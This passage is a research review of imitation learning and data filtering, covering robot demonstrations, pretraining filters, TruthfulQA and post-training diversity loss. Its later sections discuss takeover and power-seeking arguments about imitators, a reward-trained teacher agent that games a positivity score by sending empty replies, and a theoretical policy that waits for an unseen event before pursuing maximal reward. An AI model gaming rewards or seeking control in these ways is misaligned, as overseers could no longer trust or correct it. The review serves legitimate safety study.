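### Filtered cloning and offline reinforcement learning

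Offline reinforcement learning also starts from fixed recordings with rewards, but it estimates how valuable each action is in each situation. Unlike a filter that accepts or rejects whole runs, it can therefore join the good beginning of one run to the good end of another, which researchers call stitching.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two theoretically for tasks in which the total reward of a run is at most 1. Their upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best policy are, up to constants:

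Cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

Offline reinforcement learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

S is the number of situations, H is the effective length of a run, and N is the number of recorded steps. Both bounds leave out a logarithmic factor. C measures how well the data cover the best policy. It is the largest ratio, over all situation-action pairs, of how often the pair occurs under that policy to how often it occurs in the data. For perfect demonstrations, C = 1.

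As N grows, every term shrinks except (C − 1)H/2, the loss that remains because the demonstrators are imperfect. With perfect demonstrations that term is zero, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than cloning in the worst case. Filtering reduces N. It can also lower C toward 1, but it can raise C without limit if it removes the only recordings of something the best policy needs to do.

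Experiments have given conflicting results about which method is better. Kumar and colleagues report that offline reinforcement learning beat cloning, including versions that use rewards, on long tasks in navigation, robot manipulation and Atari games. They also list earlier studies with the opposite result, including work by Mandlekar and colleagues on graded robot operators. More recently, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that removing low-performing runs and cloning the rest with a simple network matched or beat Decision Transformer on robot and walking tasks with sparse rewards. But Decision Transformer doesn't estimate the value of actions, so this result is little evidence about methods that do. Filtering seems hard to beat when runs are short and simply succeed or fail, while stitching can help more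 on long tasks with noisy recordings.

### Curating robot demonstrations

Robot demonstrations usually all succeed, so a filter can't use success to tell them apart. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) propose Demo-SCORE, which uses the robot's own attempts instead. They train a policy on all the demonstrations and let it attempt the task at several points during training. They then train a small classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones, discard the demonstrations that look like the failures, and train a new policy on the rest.

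They tested it on a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, with six mixtures of human demonstrations and scripted strategies. The average success rates were:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 79.9% |
| All demonstrations, plus a success or failure label on each run | 87.1% |
| All demonstrations, plus the robot's successful attempts | 88.2% |
| Demo-SCORE | 94.4% |

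Demo-SCORE removed 16% to 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. On four tasks with a physical robot, it raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points, with 30 trials per policy. Every demonstration had succeeded, so the filter was removing strategies the robot couldn't reproduce reliably. For example, it tended to drop demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above instead of from the side. The mixtures combined strategies that differ in reliability, so these gains may be larger than a filter would achieve on ordinary data.

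*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each demonstration contributes to a policy's success. It runs the policy 25 to 100 times and uses influence functions, which approximate how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. A demonstration ranks high if giving it more weight would make the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely.

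CUPID's simulated tests used the multi-operator data of Mandlekar and colleagues, in which operators are graded by skill. Policies trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected did at least as well as policies from a method that selected for quality, even though CUPID's selection had lower grades. The benefit of removing data varied greatly between tasks. About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best results at lifting an object. On a complex two-armed task, fewer than a third of the demonstrations gave better results than a published policy trained on all of them. On the square-nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

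The experiment most relevant to variety used a physical robot that had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and one-third picked it up and moved it first. Agia and colleagues then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and always failed. Selecting demonstrations by quality score didn't help, because the pick-up demonstrations varied more, which lowered their scores. CUPID favored the pick-up demonstrations, and the resulting policy succeeded in 84–88% of 25 trials. CUPID had an advantage because it learned from failures with the altered bin, whereas a score computed from the demonstrations alone couldn't reflect the change.

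Other studies of robot data report similar gains. In *Quality over Quantity* (2026), a method that also uses influence functions reached 86.7% success on a physical robot, compared with 56.7% for the best alternative data selection method. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), people taught a robot to open a microwave, and fine-tuning on the best 60% of each person's demonstrations consistently gave better results than using all of them, though the comparison had only 20 trials per policy.

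### Filtering text before pretraining

Developers of language models typically discard most of the web text they collect. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026) tested whether this is necessary. They took 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter, which required a few common English words, kept 50.4% of the tokens, and the strictest, a full quality pipeline, kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, often repeating the data, and measured how well each model predicted three collections of cleaner text.

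With little computation, the unfiltered data gave the worst results, but after enough training it gave better results than all five filters for models with at least 330 million parameters. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking most of the filters. Larger models even benefited from some text that seemed useless. When Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order, the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than with the original data alone, except when the shuffled text was eight times as large as the original.

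Filtering is still useful despite these results. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat one standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. They also measure how well a model can predict good text as it reads, not what it writes by default. A model that imitates the unfiltered web still reproduces its junk unless something else, such as a prompt, a label or post-training, selects the good part.

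Mohri and colleagues attribute the robustness to junk usually being recognizable. A large model can treat junk as a separate kind of text, while a small one has to use the same limited capacity for junk and good text. Recognizing junk doesn't help with errors that look like good text, and the researchers expect a model that sees the capital of France given as Copenhagen often enough to learn that error. It doesn't help at the stop sign either, because careful and careless drivers face the same situation there.

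To see how common such errors are, they searched the archive for documents related to test questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in every subject. But these were textbook topics such as astronomy and genetics, and the ratio could be much worse for popular misconceptions.

Less extreme filters seem useful at ordinary scales. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a quality filter helps mainly by removing bad data at scale. Small collections of excellent text lack diversity, so they work better as a guide for the filter than as training data. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a language model labeled the quality of individual lines in a sample of web text, and those labels were used to train a classifier that rated the rest. Small models trained on the filtered text did better on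 HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, even with up to 25% less data. The paper does not compare this filter with randomly removing the same amount of text.

### The costs of filtering, and some remedies

Every filter relies on a signal of quality, which can be wrong. If a classifier catches 90% of bad recordings and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, 0.6% of the remaining drivers at the obstacle are reckless. At the stop sign, where the bad behavior is more common, 14% of the remaining drivers roll through. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering is very sensitive to wrong labels, but that even a poor classifier can work if it rejects anything doubtful and the model is larger. If the classifier at the stop sign caught 99% of bad recordings but wrongly rejected 40% of good ones, 2.4% of the remaining drivers would roll through, and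 only a quarter of the recordings would remain.

When it is easy to run a policy many times, its successes and failures can be used to judge the quality of demonstrations. Demo-SCORE still reached a 92.0% success rate on the square-nut task with only ten attempts at each of the earlier checkpoints.

Discarding demonstrations hurts rare good behavior most, because a smaller sample is more likely to contain no example of it. Soft weights and quality labels reduce this problem because they keep every demonstration. Filtering segments instead of whole demonstrations also reduces it. When Demo-SCORE filtered segments, its average success rate was 93.4%, close to the 94.4% it reached with whole demonstrations.

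Filtering can also remove examples of recovering from mistakes. A person who misses a grasp and tries again takes longer and scores worse than one who succeeds immediately, so a strict filter drops the whole recording. The imitator will still miss sometimes, but it has no example of what to do next. This might be one reason removing data hurt performance on the square-nut task in the CUPID experiments, though this wasn't tested. In the Demo-SCORE paper, Chen and colleagues warn that their method may reduce the range of situations the policy has learned to handle, and recommend it for the final stage of training, not for pretraining. Filtering by segment could drop the missed grasp and keep the second attempt. Their comparison measured only overall success, so it doesn't show whether recoveries survived.

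Filtering can also reduce the share of text in a particular style or from a particular group of people. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier findings that filtering toxic text can amplify existing social biases. Suppose 10% of harmless text is in a minority dialect, and a toxicity classifier wrongly rejects 40% of the dialect text but only 5% of the rest. The dialect's share of the remaining text falls to 6.6%, and an imitator that matches the filtered distribution perfectly will reproduce that lower share. Weighting each remaining dialect text by 0.95/0.60 ≈ 1.6 restores the original 10%, but this requires knowing which texts are in the dialect and how often the classifier wrongly rejects them.

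## Which human behaviors an imitator inherits

Sharpening changes how often a behavior occurs based on how common it already is, while filtering changes it based on how a scorer rates it. Behaviors can be common or rare, and good or poor, and the drivers at the obstacle and the stop sign illustrate all four combinations. The sharpened imitator below samples at a temperature of 0.5, and the filter makes no mistakes.

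| Human behavior | Example | Exact copy | Sharpened | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and good | Passing slowly on the left | 50% | 68.5% | 52.6% |
| Common and poor | Rolling through the stop sign | 60% | 69% | 0% |
| Rare and good | Waiting for the road to clear | 15% | 6.2% | 15.8% |
| Rare and poor | Squeezing past at speed | 5% | 0.7% | 0% |

Sharpening does harm in the two middle rows. The filter does well in all four rows, but only because the table assumes a perfect scorer. If the scorer rated a popular myth as true, the filter would keep the myth and discard the corrections, which is worse than copying people exactly.

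### Common and poor: widely held falsehoods

People repeat some false claims more often than they correct them, so a model that copies their writing will too. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the model's training distribution. For example, a better imitator of human text would be more likely to claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. GPT-3 made a different kind of error when it gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. A better imitator would make that mistake less often.

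Lin and colleagues' test has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics. They dropped early questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more without checking them against the model. Each model answered in a full sentence at temperature zero, and the researchers judged the answers themselves. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful. A separate score records whether the answer is informative.

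A human participant with internet access gave truthful answers to 94% of a sample of 250 questions. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58%. Its answers were both true and informative 21% of the time, so almost two-thirds of its truthful answers avoided the question or missed its point.

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but useless answer about glass and reflections, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

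Selecting questions that GPT-3 got wrong could have produced some of this trend, since those questions might have an odd style that confuses large models. But GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, although Lin and colleagues had not selected questions against it, and paraphrasing the questions changed little. When they edited one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. These control questions also cover the common and good case in which most writers are right, so a better imitator is right more often.

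The models were sampled at temperature zero, so this tests sharpened imitators, and a model may repeat a myth every time even if only a small majority of writers do. The questions were also chosen to be hard, so 58% understates how truthful GPT-3 was on ordinary topics.

The trend with size has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lin and colleagues had expected prompting and fine-tuning to help more than increasing size. The reversal fits that expectation, but the newer models differ from GPT-3 in both size and post-training, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

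Some of the improvement may also not reflect greater truthfulness. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025) in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and his coauthors responded with a two-choice version. Even there, according to *Judging by the cover*, a simple classifier can tell true answers from false ones without the question, using six surface features such as word count and number of negations. Choosing the true answer from a list is also easier than writing it unprompted, so a multiple-choice score is a poor measure of how often a model states a myth when it writes its own answer.

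### Rare and good: expert knowledge and minority views

Suppose 5% of the people who write about a medical question know the answer, 60% repeat a misconception and 35% say they don't know. An exact copy gives the right answer 5% of the time. Sampling at T = 0.5 cuts that to about 0.5% and raises the misconception to 74%. Sharpening helped in chess but doesn't help here, because the majority shares one mistake. A filter that removes false statements but accepts "I don't know" raises the right answer only to 12.5%, because most of the writers who pass it don't know the answer. Getting the expert's answer reliably requires a scorer that also rewards informative answers, and that scorer needs either the expert's level of knowledge or some way to check answers.

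With minority views there may be no right answer, and the aim is for the imitator to express each view as often as people do. Surveys are useful for measuring this because the share of people who gave each answer is known. In silicon sampling, a researcher describes a person to a language model, usually by facts such as age, sex and place of residence, and asks the model to answer as that person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the practice to a study in which such prompts reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys.

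Simulated respondents predict averages fairly well. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) ranked 22 candidate questions by their average simulated answer, and the correlation with the human ranking was 0.71. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which simulations predicted survey-experiment effects, which are differences between two averages, about as well as human forecasters did.

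The spread of answers is much less accurate. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that studies consistently find too little variance, and groups that are flattened or caricatured. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found the same problem when models simulated a 2010 experiment on buying instant noodles in Korea under 12 promotional conditions. The experiment's data were not public, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them. The models reproduced people's preferences under each condition reasonably well, but not the variation in how many packs people bought, and they missed the extremes.

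Sharpening would produce both the low variance within groups and the exaggerated differences between them. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. At T = 0.5 the shares become 84% and 31%. Opinion within each group looks more uniform than it is, and the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 54.

Sharpening can't explain every error, though. On a yes-or-no question, it never changes which group is more in favor. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, simulated Black respondents kept their windows open for less time than simulated White respondents, but the small real difference was in the opposite direction. The simulation also predicted almost no difference between city and county residents, although city residents kept theirs open noticeably longer. *Probable but Not Valid* cites evidence that the bias in simulated answers to the World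 Values Survey varies by topic, so one fixed correction wouldn't remove it.

Open-ended answers lose variety in a different way. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written answers to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical human answer had 12 words and one theme, while the typical model answer had 31 words and four themes. The model answers were also more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the human answers. Deleting the data came up in 29.6% of human answers and 11.1% of model answers. Because each model answer combined concerns that different people raised separately, counting the themes in the whole collection would overstate how well the models reproduce human variety.

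Real people's answers to different questions are also correlated, but loosely and in particular ways. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* cites a study in which simulated philosophers' views on different questions were too strongly correlated. It also cites a study in which a statistical model of the correlations between answers, with no language model involved, did as well as the best simulated respondents.

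Giving the model more information about each person helps. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, some simulated people had only demographic facts and others had a real person's survey answers. Those with survey answers varied more on all four scales, and only they reproduced effects that depend on three characteristics at once. However, the researchers removed only the answer they wanted to predict, so closely related answers may have revealed it. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, a model fine-tuned on an earlier round of the survey it was simulating learned which questions divide people most, but still underestimated how divided people are on them.

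These results are weak evidence about exact imitation, because models that follow an instruction to play a person have usually been through post-training, which can itself remove variety.

### Rare and poor: harmful outputs at scale

If an imitator gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over N uses, it gives pN harmful answers on average.

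| Rate of harmful answers | Chance that 1,000 tests find none | Expected number in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 1 |

Tests that find no harmful answers give only an upper limit on the rate of such answers. If n tests find none, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of finding none is about 5%. After 3,000 such tests, the rate could still be about one in 1,000, which would produce 10,000 harmful answers in 10 million uses. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 tests with no harmful answers.

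If people give harmful replies at a rate of one in 100,000 and an imitator matches that rate, ten million replies from either would contain about 100 harmful ones. The human ones would come from different people in different moods, while the model's may be concentrated on particular queries that anyone can repeat. If one query in 1,000 gets a harmful answer 1% of the time and the rest never do, the overall rate is still one in 100,000, but someone who asks one of the bad queries 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. If every query had the same one-in-100,000 rate, the chance would be 0.1%.

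The forecasts by Jones and colleagues account for this because they start from each query's own probability of eliciting the behavior. They covered behaviors such as helping to synthesize dangerous chemicals and seeking power. The method presumably requires that later queries resemble the tested ones. Users who deliberately search for queries that elicit these behaviors would find them sooner than the forecast implies.

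Sharpening can suppress rare harmful answers much more than filtering does. If one acceptable answer has almost all the remaining probability, sampling at T = 0.5 reduces the rate of a harmful answer from one in 10,000 to about one in 100 million. A filter that catches 90% of the bad examples reduces it only to about one in 100,000. This advantage disappears whenever the harmful answer is the likely one, and the earlier part of a text can make it likely.

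### How context selects the people an imitator copies

For a language model, the text so far is evidence about who is writing. *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus (quoted in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*), describes the ideal result of training a language model as conditional inference over the training distribution. The output of such a model is a sample from the likely continuations of the text so far.

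Lin and colleagues mention that models trained on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, learn to produce buggy code. How often they do so should depend on the code in the prompt. Suppose 95% of programmers are careful and make a mistake in 5% of their functions, while the other 5% are careless and make one in 80%. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a mistake in the next function:

| Functions already in the file | Chance that the author is careless | Next function flawed, exact copy | Next function flawed, T = 0.5 |
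|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| One, flawed | 46% | 39% | 30% |
| Two, both flawed | 93% | 75% | 90% |

The same mistake is rare in an empty file and common after two flawed functions, so sharpening nearly removes it in the first case and makes it more frequent in the second. An exact imitator repeats the mistake after flawed functions even if it could write perfect code, because its task is to continue the file as its author would. Each flawed function it writes is further evidence of a careless author and makes another flaw more likely, which is one way faults can accumulate over a sequence.

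Context can also select good behavior, as does the marker that Korbak and colleagues placed before good text. In *TruthfulQA*, prompts that encouraged or discouraged truthfulness significantly changed how truthful the largest GPT-3 was, but did not significantly change the share of its answers that were both true and informative. The prompt that encouraged truthfulness seems to have led the model to imitate cautious writers more than knowledgeable ones.

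A question can also imply a false belief. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) paired 25 facts with matching falsehoods and presented each falsehood to the model Minerva-7B in five ways. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly, and the errors were concentrated in prompts that took the falsehood for granted. In 25 of the 29, the researchers could still read the true answer from the model's internal activity. The model correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises. Imitation could explain these results, since people who answer a question usually accept its premise, but the study does not test whether the model learned the habit that way.

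### Exact imitation as a safe design

The safety case for imitation is that an exact copy of a person never does anything the person wouldn't do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and does it, in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. A copycat would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano regards this guarantee as simple and robust, but argues that it fails for a system that can't copy people exactly.

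In his example, a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By reverse KL, the robot that best mimics the person knocks the pile over every time. Its reverse KL is ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0, while any robot that sometimes stacks the blocks has an infinite reverse KL, because the person never takes 10 seconds. Forward KL is infinite for every available policy, because none can stack the blocks in 3 seconds, so it can't rank them.

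The robot copies the rare, poor behavior because it is the only human behavior within its abilities. Dropping modes is therefore not the safe way to fail here that Ke and colleagues describe. The user wants slow, successful stacking, which never appears in the recordings. Christiano suggests falling back on maximizing something, such as a rating of how well an action achieves the intended result, but this brings back the risks that imitation was meant to avoid.

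In a second essay, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes changing the demonstrations instead. A person, Hugh, always performs the task. An AI system, Arthur, tries to produce output that looks like Hugh's, and another, Eva, tries to tell their outputs apart. Hugh also tries to make his output look like Arthur's while still completing the task. In the block example, Hugh would learn to stack slowly, and Arthur could then copy him. Only Hugh aims at a result in the world, so Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely.

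The scheme works only for tasks that Hugh and Arthur can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no common way to move. Eva must also be about as capable as Arthur, and Hugh must understand her judgments well enough to adapt to them. Christiano adds that the procedure takes a lot of human work, and that going beyond the abilities Hugh and Arthur share would need a further method.

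Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend pure imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell from a person, which should not be true of an advanced imitator.

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. One is from Krueger (2019), who argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible model trained on human decisions should recover the planning process behind them. The worry is that perfect planning toward a goal may be simpler to describe than human planning, so the imitator might learn perfect planning instead, which for many goals would include taking control of people and resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that a single model has to fit all the recordings,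 and no person in them plans that way.

Another of the six depends on context. If the text so far reads like a story about a superintelligent AI, the imitator might continue it by having the AI seize power. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation would describe a takeover without including a workable plan.

Their conclusion covers only extinction, so an exact copy could still commit fraud as often as people do. It also depends on how people would behave with total power, which nobody has had, so there are no recordings of that behavior. Very few people would accept extinction, but many copies acting many times would sometimes behave like those few, so the argument also holds only if the imitator is no more able than people to cause extinction.

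That last condition is uncertain for language models. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting everything on the internet can require more than human intelligence. A scientist can copy down an instrument's reading, but a model has to know something about the experiment to predict it. Such a model might still write only what people write. Its extra ability matters more if later training rewards it for something other than matching human text.

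### Staying close to an imitator

Developers usually train assistants further with a reward and penalize the model for departing from the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty may not keep the model's behavior close to that of people, even if the base model imitates people well.

The first problem is the direction of the divergences. Imitation keeps KL(human || imitator) small and the penalty keeps KL(policy || imitator) small, but neither limits KL(policy || human). For example, an imitator that drives into the obstacle 1% of the time, which no human does, still has a low KL(human || imitator). A trained policy that behaves identically to the imitator has a KL(policy || imitator) of zero but an infinite KL(policy || human).

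The second problem is that an imitator has to stay open-minded about situations it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of the human and gives shorter programs more weight at the start. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any model that fits the human recordings.
2. Construct a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
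3. The recordings can't distinguish the two, because the event is not in them.
4. If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
5. A trained policy can therefore wait for the event and follow the twin, at a total cost of at most about Δ bits of KL.

Δ is small if the reward and the event are simple to describe, and it is added only once, however long the policy continues. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this is extremely slow. This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument, because someone who samples from the imitator will rarely see the twin's behavior, while reward training searches for it.

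To test part of this, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat, with the base model Mixtral-8x7B playing the student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. They strictly limited the agent's KL from the base model to 10 or 20 nats (the unit for KL calculated with natural logarithms) over the whole 256-token chat. Making an event of probability m certain requires a KL of ln(1/m), so 10 nats is enough to make the agent always do something the base model does once in 22,000 chats, and 20 nats is enough for something it does once in 485 million.

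With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. Almost all of the KL divergence from the base model came from the first few replies. After several empty replies, the base model assigns high probability to more of them, so continued silence adds little divergence. As in the flawed-code effect, the context makes the behavior likely, but here the agent writes the context that favors its preferred behavior.

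In longer chats, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats of KL, and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total KL rather than KL per token. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of chats and preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond this way to a student, so the policy must be further from people than from the base model. They did not measure the human rate. The experiment is also small, and the silent teacher it produced was unhelpful rather than dangerous. Each limit had three usable runs, after they discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had not learned to earn much reward. They acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm the theory's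 claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple.

Changing the measure of distance doesn't fix this. With a limit of 0.01 on total variation distance, even a perfect copy of humans as the reference would allow the policy to do something no human ever does 1% of the time. Their proposed solution is a different imitator, which keeps every model of the human that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them does. It uses the leftover probability to ask for help. With three plausible models of the drivers, the result would be:

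| | Left | Right | Wait | Squeeze past | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Model 2 | 45% | 35% | 16% | 4% | – |
| Model 3 | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 45% | 30% | 15% | 0% | 10% |

If the true human is among the plausible models, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does, so a policy close to the imitator is at least as close to the human. The imitator also asks for help less often over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale, and Cohen and colleagues say that staying close to it could limit performance beyond human level.

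The cautious imitator also treats rare good behavior no better than rare bad behavior. If one plausible model gave waiting a probability of zero, the imitator would never wait. If all the models agreed that 5% of drivers squeeze past, it would sometimes squeeze past too, because the guarantee only rules out things that people don't do.

Commenters on the LessWrong forum raised other limits when discussing *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One wrote that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another thought that people can judge results in a wider range of situations than they can judge behavior, so they might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if they wouldn't have taken some of the steps toward it. The opposing view was that wherever past rewards are a good guide to new situations, past normal behavior probably is too.

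One commenter compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The commenter suggests applying the KL penalty to summaries of the text as well as to individual tokens. In a chat where the teacher never speaks, each token may look normal once the silence has begun, but a summary of the chat would probably look strange. The commenter had not tested this idea.

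## How much variety alignment training removes from language models

Assistants give less varied answers than the base models they come from. Researchers broadly agree on this, but not on which stage of training is responsible, or on how much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes.

### From base model to assistant

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues next-token training on chosen answers, which now often come from other language models.
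2. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it.
3. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes answers, a program tests them (for instance by running the code), and training makes the successful ones more likely.

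Evidence that alignment training reduces variety goes back several years. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a finding by Kirk and colleagues that RLHF models produce less diverse outputs than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists low entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models. It adds that they may lose the base model's calibration, meaning that their probabilities no longer match how often they are right.

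*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites West and Potts (2025), who found that base models produce more diverse outputs than aligned ones, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which found very similar outputs across aligned models of many families and sizes. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) cites *NoveltyBench* (2025), a test of whether models are as diverse as people, as evidence that post-training reduces diversity.

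Earlier studies reached different conclusions about which training step reduces variety. According to Karouzos and colleagues, those studies attributed the loss of variety to supervised fine-tuning for reasoning problems, DPO for stories, and the reward step for other creative tasks.

### Four measures of variety

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and compared them in four ways.

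| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | A small model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. | Opposite opinions on one topic can have similar vectors. |
| Effective number of distinct answers (Vendi score) | This is e to the power of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, after dividing the matrix by the number of answers. | It uses the same vectors, so it isn't an independent check. |
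| Contradiction | A classifier estimates whether each answer implies or contradicts each other answer. A score near 0 means that they imply one another, 1 means that they are neutral, and more than 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement. | A range of views and plain incoherence look the same. |
| Word variety | This counts the different phrases of one to five words, relative to the number expected from a random draw of the same length. | Sixteen paraphrases of one answer count as varied. |

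Suppose 8 of the 16 answers are copies of one text and the other 8 are copies of an unrelated text. Then 64 of the 120 pairs differ, so the embedding distance is 0.53, and the effective number of answers is 2. If 15 are copies of one text and the other is unrelated, the distance falls to 0.125 and the effective number to 1.26.

Karouzos and colleagues point out that none of these measures identifies which views have disappeared. A model could score high on diversity after losing a whole viewpoint, or score low while still expressing the views that matter most.

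### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Olmo 3 is a family of language models whose developers released the weights after every stage of post-training, along with the data. This allowed Karouzos and colleagues to follow the loss from stage to stage. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each:

- the base model;
- three stages of a "Think" line, which reasons in writing before it answers;
- three stages of an "Instruct" line, which answers directly;
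- six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks covered summarization, programming, mathematics and other reasoning, following instructions, story writing, and contested questions. Most tasks had 500 prompts. All models sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and the researchers removed the written reasoning before comparing answers.

The average changes in embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance, were:

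| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (Think) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction (Instruct) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished reasoning model and 0.11 in the finished instruction model. The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the effective number was 1.3 for the reasoning model's 16 answers.

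Word variety often rose while embedding distance fell. For stories, the reasoning line's word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that aligned models use varied wording to say the same thing. The reasoning line's word variety rose on 10 of the 15 tasks and fell on five, mostly in mathematics and programming. Some of the rise may come from the base model's weaknesses. Holtzman and colleagues found with GPT-2 that base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, and repetition lowers the count of different phrases. At its recommended settings, the base model's word variety for stories was 0.36, up from 0.23.

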